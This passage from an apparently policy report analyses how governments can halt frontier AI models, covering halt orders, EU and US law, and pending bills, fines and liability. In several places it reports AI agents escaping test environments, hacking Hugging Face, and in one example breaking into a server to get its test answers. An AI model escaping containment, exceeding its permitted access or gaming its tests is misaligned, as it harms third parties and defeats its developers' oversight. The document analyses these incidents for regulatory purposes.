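| Design | Who must prove what | Likely speed | Cost of wrongly stopping a model | Cost of wrongly allowing one |
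|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Developer: the model is safe enough | Weeks or months, with the model off the market | Users wait, and few notice what they are missing | Customers trust an unsafe product |
| Agency halt order | Agency: the model is dangerous | Hours or days | Services stop without warning | Harm continues until officials feel sure |
| Court order | Agency, to a judge's satisfaction | Days or weeks | The same, though a judge may catch the mistake | Harm continues during the case |
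| Recall | Agency: a released model is unsafe | Hours for hosted models | Businesses lose a tool they rely on | Some harm has probably happened already |

All four designs assume that the developer can switch a model off. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrictions (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Throttling is useful because a regulator could block a model's use for hacking, for example, while hospitals kept using it to summarise records.

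### How sure a regulator should be

The less evidence a regulator requires before stopping a model, the fewer dangerous models it will stop too late, but the more harmless ones it will stop. Suppose a 45-day halt costs 20 million dollars a day in lost sales, or 900 million dollars in total. If the halt is meant to prevent an attack that would do 1 billion dollars of damage, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 90 percentage points. If the attack would do 100 billion dollars of damage, a reduction of 0.9 percentage points is enough.

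The sales a developer loses when its model is stopped probably overstate the harm to society, since customers can often switch to another model. The standard of proof should still depend on how serious the danger is. Preliminary evidence should be enough to stop a model that might help cause a pandemic, but a model that might defraud some of its users should face a milder remedy unless the evidence is stronger.

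False alarms can also draw attention away from the real danger. In May 2011 officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of E. coli. Spanish growers said they were losing about 200 million euros a week, but the bacteria had come from sprouts, which people went on eating. After a cyberattack, a regulator could likewise halt the wrong AI model and leave the dangerous one running, so it should keep investigating after it issues the order.

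### The AI Office's corrective powers

Europe already has a law for this purpose. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also applies to products that customers already have. The act calls these measures requests, but they are in effect orders because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

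The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, this test does not apply to withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still need good evidence, because EU courts strike down measures that go further than their purpose requires.

A typical case would probably go through these steps:

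1. The AI Office requests information, or its scientific panel warns it of a risk.
2. The office or its appointed experts evaluate the model.
3. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
4. If it intends to impose a measure, it gives the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.
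5. The Commission adopts the measure and gives its reasons. The developer can go to the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Testing would take a few weeks and the developer would have two weeks to reply, so the full procedure would take at least a month or two. The urgent version could be much quicker, but the AI Office would need to have its evidence ready. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced only the information requests of August, and no order to mitigate a model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

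An order under Article 93 would also leave the model available outside the EU. Because the act's coverage of unreleased models is disputed, a developer could argue that the Commission has no power to stop a model used only inside the company.

An Italian case suggests how an urgent order might work. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the GDPR. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the authority published a list of changes it wanted, including better information for users and age checks. OpenAI made enough of them for the service to return on 28 April. The order was quick and disruptive, but the conditions for lifting it were public.

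### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced two models off the market under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington after the announcement, especially in the Trump administration, which had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months.

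On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic announced the order the same day and withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. It wanted to avoid the risk of breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company that sells access online can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from but seldom knows the customer's citizenship. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

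The legal basis was export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's rules also count giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The department can impose licence requirements on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China.

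It was less clear whether these rules covered people who used a model on Anthropic's servers without receiving a copy. The department had generally treated remote use of software as a service, which its rules did not control. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not clearly cover it. Because Anthropic complied at once, the order took effect before any court could consider the question.

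American Action Forum attributes the order to growing concern about cybersecurity, but a ban based on nationality addresses that concern poorly. An American criminal could still have used the models, as could a foreign spy who lied about his nationality, while a Canadian hospital could not have used them to find weaknesses in its own network. Anthropic removed this anomaly by withdrawing the models altogether, but every legitimate user lost access.

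Lawyers and commentators mostly criticised the way the government had acted. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026) drew on his experience as a legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department to examine controls he called "unprecedented". *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treated the order as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system. American Action Forum added that without a clear statute, governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced AI.

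Export controls let the government act within a day, as fast as any emergency power in the bills now before Congress. But the law did not require it to publish criteria for stopping a model, hold a hearing or say what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and from much of the usual court review. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid being stopped themselves.

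### How a voluntary framework became a licence

A few days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as setting up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, in which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

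After the Anthropic case, reviews were still voluntary, but refusing the government had become risky. Developers had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no law required it to. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

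The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October. The public did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments. The last question affects the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, which both want access to models before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

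A government has good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train their models to pass. It has much less reason to hide the procedure. Unless outsiders know which models the government reviews and how long the reviews take, they can't judge whether it stops dangerous models or mainly slows down companies it dislikes. A future administration could also drop the arrangement, because it has no basis in statute.

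### The three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would give the government explicit power to stop models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow stronger state laws. The bills otherwise differ considerably, and a fourth draft that Anthropic circulated differs even more.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
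|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | Revised in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft | Leaked in October, under revision |
| Rule before release | No federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards | No federal safety standard |
| Who tests models | Licensed independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
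| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Federal court |
| Stronger state safety laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly overridden |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least let developers read the requirement and courts apply it. But a shortage of testers would delay every release.

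The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and again before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of sponsor Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the halt power as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the bill would follow after 18 months. That order makes sense because an emergency power requires less preparation than a system of standards. But until the evaluators were in place, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on companies, whistleblowers and outside researchers to learn of an emergency.

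The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets out its halt power in the most detail. It would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as helping with a weapon or evading human control.

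The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but in an emergency the Secretary could issue the order without waiting for either. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show its evidence and bear the burden of proof.

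A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. Each order would state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

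An order would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the outputs or weights of the halted model, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could train a near-copy and release it under a new name.

These safeguards would have corrected most of the faults in the June procedure. The Secretary would have had to make a written determination about the danger and apply the order to American and foreign users alike, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. But Anthropic would not necessarily have got its models back sooner, since it was without them for 19 days and a provisional order may last 45.

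The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is clearly meant to prevent another improvised order. But the clause applies only when the government acts for that reason, so an official who justified an export ban as a way to preserve America's lead over China, without mentioning catastrophe, might still avoid the procedure.

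Judicial review is a weaker part of the design. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 and got a decision on day 40 might wait six weeks to see a judge. If a mistaken provisional order lapsed without a final order, a court might never review it. The court would also have to uphold any final order that was reasonable and lawful.

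American mining law is faster, allowing federal inspectors to immediately stop surface coal mining that puts the public in imminent danger. The mine's owner can ask for temporary relief, and the government must answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1981, finding that the Constitution allows a halt before a hearing if the danger is urgent and a prompt hearing follows. Congress could adopt a similar deadline for AI, with an independent official deciding within a week whether the evidence is good enough to continue the halt until a full hearing.

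Another gap in the July bill is that its halt power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the regulator could raise but not lower. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below it. A statute could avoid this by letting the Secretary stop any general-purpose model that poses the same danger. This would burden few small developers, because very few would ever receive an order.

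*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision made the bill a minimum standard that state laws can exceed, and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. It also reports that California has proposed its own emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. State powers could be a useful backup if federal officials were slow or unwilling to act. But if 50 states could each stop a model, developers would face a much greater risk of a false alarm stopping their models.

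### A halt that needs a court

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let judges decide whether to halt an AI model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The text does not name Anthropic, but the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to criticism of it by promising revisions.

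Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

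Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the earlier example, a judge who counted only the $900 million in lost sales would never approve a halt, even to prevent $100 billion of damage. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a halt harder to obtain than under existing law.

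Anthropic had lost two products by letter, so it understandably preferred to have an independent judge examine the evidence first. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious administration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

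However, an independent check can come after the halt. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but only if the government has persuasive evidence ready. The government is least likely to have that evidence in the first days after a new kind of incident. A better compromise would let the agency stop a model for a week on its own authority and require a court's approval to extend the halt. The judge would consider both the danger of releasing the model and the harm from stopping it.

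### Free speech and model weights

In the United States, the First Amendment may limit the government's power to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order that blocks speech in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government lost because it could not justify such an order. In 1979, however, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication had printed similar information.

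Courts have also protected computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code was speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The ban was easier to justify because it targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

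Model weights seem closer to the DVD program. Researchers learn from studying them, but people don't read them to find out what the publisher thinks, and most download them to run the model. A court would probably accept a narrow restriction based on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. It would be much less likely to accept a restriction based on the political opinions the model expresses. The Supreme Court has not settled how far the First Amendment protects weights, so any such law would face litigation.

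If courts did give weights full protection, the procedure for stopping their publication would matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required a board's approval before anyone could show a film. It held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. By that standard, MONITOR's approval requirement and the weeks FRONTIER allows without a judge's review would both be vulnerable if the government used them to stop publication. The Court has since been more lenient towards permits that do not depend on what people say, such as those for using a park.

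Hosted models raise fewer problems because the company runs a service and doesn't publish anything others could copy, but the law is unsettled there too. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Congress could reduce the risk by writing separate rules for hosted services and published weights. An agency could halt a hosted service on its own authority, while an order against publishing weights would go to a judge within a few days. If a court struck down the rule on weights, the power over hosted services would survive.

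### Does licensing protect the big companies?

When OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that the leading company wanted a barrier against its competitors, since a large company can more easily spare the lawyers, testers and time needed to get a licence.

Drug regulation gives this argument some support. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective, in addition to proof that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half. Later researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes, since Britain also introduced fewer new drugs in those years without the same law, but they still found that regulation had reduced innovation.

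The direct cost of regulating frontier AI is a weak objection if the law covers only the largest companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives the sponsors' argument that the bill spares smaller developers by basing its main duties on spending. In the July text, most of those duties applied to developers that had spent at least 1 billion dollars on AI over three years and earned more than 50 million. Even if a licence cost 10 million dollars, that would be at most 1 per cent of such a company's AI spending over those three years.

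Delay is a more serious problem. While a challenger waits for approval, its competitors can keep selling the models they already have. The challenger could lose most of its advantage in a three-month wait, because the leaders may have caught up by the time it can start selling. A law could reduce the damage by giving every developer the same short deadline and reviewing models in the order companies submit them.

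Licensing also lets officials favour particular companies, whatever their size. If the criteria are secret, a company with friends in the government may be approved quickly while its competitor answers another round of questions, and neither the competitor nor a court can easily show that this was unfair. The unpublished 2026 framework already carries this risk. Published criteria and written reasons for each refusal would let a rejected developer compare its case with those of approved companies.

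## Making violations cost more than compliance

A halt order can stop one dangerous model in an emergency. The rest of the time, regulators rely on developers to obey the rules when nobody is checking, and a developer that could profit from a violation needs a reason to comply.

### When breaking the law pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. He later said the idea came to him when he was late for a student's exam and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He estimated his chance of getting a ticket, compared the likely cost with the price of the car park, and parked on the street.

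A company that reasons this way will obey a rule only if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the violation. If the penalty arrives t years later, the company can invest the money in the meantime. At a yearly return of r, the condition becomes

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a developer with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year, the maximum is 1.5 billion dollars. If the developer has a 20 per cent chance of being fined that much, the expected fine is 300 million dollars. It takes in about 4.2 billion dollars a month, so releasing a model a month early could easily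 be worth the risk.

The 20 per cent is only illustrative, and revenue overstates the gain because the company has costs and would go on selling older models while it waited. Suppose a month's delay reduced its profit by only a tenth of that month's revenue, or about 420 million dollars. Breaking the rule would still pay unless the chance of the maximum fine reached 28 per cent. A developer afraid of losing its lead to a competitor might value the month far more highly.

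State penalties are much smaller. California's frontier AI law allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20 per cent | Time the company needs to earn the expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 2 days |
| California, per violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
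| New York, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 | 6 minutes |

The low penalty caps matter less for duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, so it has little to gain by refusing. It has more to gain by not reporting honestly when an honest report would embarrass it or delay a product.

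Small fines can even increase violations. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres start fining parents about three dollars for collecting their children late. The number of late pickups roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to see the fine as the price of a service. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may not behave like parents, but a developer could also come to treat a fine worth ten minutes' revenue as a fee.

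### Eight years of data protection fines

The GDPR caps fines at 4 per cent of turnover, which is higher than the AI Act's cap for violations of its rules on models, and it has a much longer record of enforcement. Campaign groups filed complaints against several large technology companies in the last week of May 2018, just as the law began to apply. The time regulators took to decide them varied greatly.

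| Company | Regulator | Months from complaint to decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France | 8 | €50 million |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 38 | €746 million |
| Meta | Ireland | 55 | €390 million |
| LinkedIn | Ireland | 77 | €310 million |

Fines have also been well below the cap. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was the largest GDPR fine up to then, but only about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue from the year before. The campaign group noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3 per cent of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were minor, so the chance of a fine for a serious breach by a large company must be higher.

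Collecting the fines takes even longer. By the end of 2025, the Irish regulator had imposed more than 4 billion euros in fines and collected about 20 million, or 0.5 per cent. Companies had appealed against most of the rest, and Irish law lets them keep the money until a court confirms the fine.

Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay after five years and can earn 15 per cent a year on its money. The expected fine of 300 million dollars then costs it about 150 million today, roughly one day's revenue. If the Commission also set the fine at a quarter of the maximum, as the Irish regulator did with Meta, the cost would fall below 40 million. Revenue growth could raise the fine, because the cap in EU competition law depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine would double for a company whose revenue doubled during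 the case.

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models itself and may be quicker than the Irish regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, two years after opening the case. But in two years, a frontier developer would have replaced the model under investigation several times.

Data protection regulators have changed companies' behaviour through orders as well as fines. They ordered Meta to stop using personal data for advertising without a valid legal basis, and in late 2023 Meta began asking European users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertisements. AI developers may likewise worry more about a halt order, which interrupts sales at once, than about a fine they might pay years later.

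### The first alleged breaches

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under a frontier AI statute, despite several accusations against OpenAI.

In February, the Midas Project complained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards. OpenAI answered that its framework required them only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under the state's AI safety law, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

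In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three breaches during the year. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the newer models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says leaves out loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

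This case looks easier for the state than the February one because it depends largely on whether the ratings exist. But three breaches would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

California's law helped even less after the Hugging Face break-in. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

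California Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older laws. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but does not mention the frontier AI statute.

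California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. He says new technology does not put its makers above the law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

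California's older unfair competition law could produce a much larger penalty than the new law. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count every misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI will no doubt deny that it misled people and dispute how the violations are counted.

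Making a company give up its profits from a violation does not deter violations by itself, because the company is no worse off if it is caught and keeps the profits if it is not. If the authorities punish one violation in five, the total penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the EU's AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies over the escaped agents. The office could open them in December, although the decision might slip to January.

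### Making it pay to confess

Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own failures. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer 100 million dollars in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else will expose the incident, and the developer would then lose the same 100 million plus a penalty of H million for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper on average only if 0.2 × (100 + H) is greater than 100, so the penalty would have to exceed 400 million dollars, far above California's maximum of 1 million for failing to report.

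Lawmakers could raise that penalty or make reporting cheaper. EU competition law does the latter by waiving the fine for the first cartel member that confesses. An AI regulator could similarly reduce fines for developers that report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue for their losses.

### Paying for harm

A fine punishes a company for breaking an existing rule, whereas liability makes it compensate the people it harms, even if no legislator foresaw how the harm would happen. Khan argues that the other duties in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would get their consequences from liability for severe harm, but notes that the company reduced liability to a single principle.

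To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. Under it, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose spending $10 million on better isolation would lower the chance of a $2 billion accident by 1 percentage point. The precaution would prevent an expected $20 million in harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

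Courts can apply this test to new technology without waiting for new rules. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for losing coal barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No statute required radios, and most tug companies did not supply them. A court could likewise find a developer careless for failing to monitor its agents, even if no law required monitoring and its competitors did not monitor theirs either.

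Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Victims then don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they cannot see. The company also has a reason to ask whether a dangerous test is worth running, as well as how to run it safely. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If courts read this as strict liability, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses without proving that the developer was careless. But "unintended" would need a careful definition, since a model that breaks into a server to find the answers to its test is in one sense pursuing the goal its developer gave it. Strict liability may also discourage useful research, because developers would pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

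Plaintiffs are already suing chatbot companies under existing law. Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, with claims including wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Boone reports that at least eight states had also sued the company over harm to users before California did. Florida's Attorney General sued in June 2026 under the state's deceptive-practices statute and common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. The claims include negligence and strict liability, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

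The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software and AI. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a case's complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not use the directive. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

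Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels researcher, raised a further problem with Soares. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an AI model escaped, courts would have to decide whether the developer could simply say it did not want this to happen, or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent it. Only the second reading gives developers a reason to improve their test environments.

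Developers often ask for a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they complied with the relevant statute. This would give them certainty, but it would fix the standard of care at whatever the legislature last wrote, so liability would go out of date as fast as any other rule. Courts could instead treat compliance as evidence of care that a victim may rebut.

### Where liability fails

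A company cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth 100 billion dollars and could cause a disaster costing 1 trillion, it has a financial reason to treat the disaster as if it would cost only 100 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth 1 billion dollars to society but only 100 million to the company, so the company will not spend 500 million on it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government's estimate of the costs rose above 20 trillion yen. The plant's owner could not pay that, and the state took control of the company.

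It may be impossible to prove that an AI model caused the harm. Someone who made a pathogen might have used several models, published papers and a friend's advice, and investigators might never recover the conversations with the models. Even if investigators had a full record, a model's developer could argue that the criminal's decision caused the deaths.

Judgments can also come too late to influence anyone. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut that to about $500 million in 2008, 19 years after the accident. The prospect of paying so much later will hardly deter a developer racing to release its next model, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to order payment.

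The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay while it still could. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate because it did limited damage but revealed a dangerous loss of control. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, which is too little if the loss was small and the possible disaster enormous.

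### Insurance and personal responsibility

Compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims. American nuclear operators must insure each site for 500 million dollars and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more, which brings the total available to roughly 16 billion dollars. Supporters of a similar rule for AI expect insurers to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as boiler insurers have done with factories since the nineteenth century.

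Opponents reply that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. If insurers charge every developer the same, an insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers may also refuse to sell cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their policies. Compulsory cover therefore makes most sense for moderate losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after an agent breaks into another company, because claims for these losses will soon give insurers data for setting prices.

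Fines, damages and premiums fall mainly on shareholders, while the executive who took the risk may already have left with a bonus. Florida is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal penalties, especially prison, are hard for a company to absorb as a business cost. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. But convictions are hard to win. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under that provision.

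Critics also fear that personal liability would drive capable people out of safety jobs, or encourage companies to appoint someone to take the blame. Britain's Online Safety Act avoids much of this problem by making senior managers criminally liable for narrower failures, such as not taking reasonable steps to ensure the company answers the regulator's demands for information. An AI law could do the same, because an executive can control whether the company's answers are honest and complete even when nobody can predict what a new model will do.

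## Slowing development so that law can catch up

Better staff, faster rules and heavier penalties all improve the legal response to AI. A government can also slow AI development to give the law time to catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. If institutions cannot act faster, somebody has to slow AI development.

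For the law to keep up, AI development would have to slow until time horizons take at least roughly L / log2(M) months to double, where L is the number of months it takes to replace a rule and M is the factor by which horizons can grow before the rule needs replacing. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

| Time the law needs | Doubling time needed if the rule tolerates 4-fold growth | If it tolerates 10-fold growth |
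|---|---|---|
| 8 months (Digital Omnibus) | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 18 months (phase-in of the draft SAFE AI Act) | 9 months | 5.4 months |
| 39 months (adoption of the AI Act) | 19.5 months | 11.7 months |

The faster legislators pass laws, the less AI development has to slow for the law to keep up. A rule that tolerates fourfold growth could almost keep up with AI at its present speed if every law took as little time as the Omnibus, but AI would have to slow to less than a fifth of that speed if every law took as long as the AI Act.

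A legal limit on AI's growth is itself a law, so it could also come too late. But legislators need to pass such a limit only once, and it can be short because it does not have to describe every danger in advance. Slowing AI down therefore makes sense for a legislature that needs years to work out detailed rules, provided it can pass one simple measure quickly.

### Duties that nobody knows how to meet

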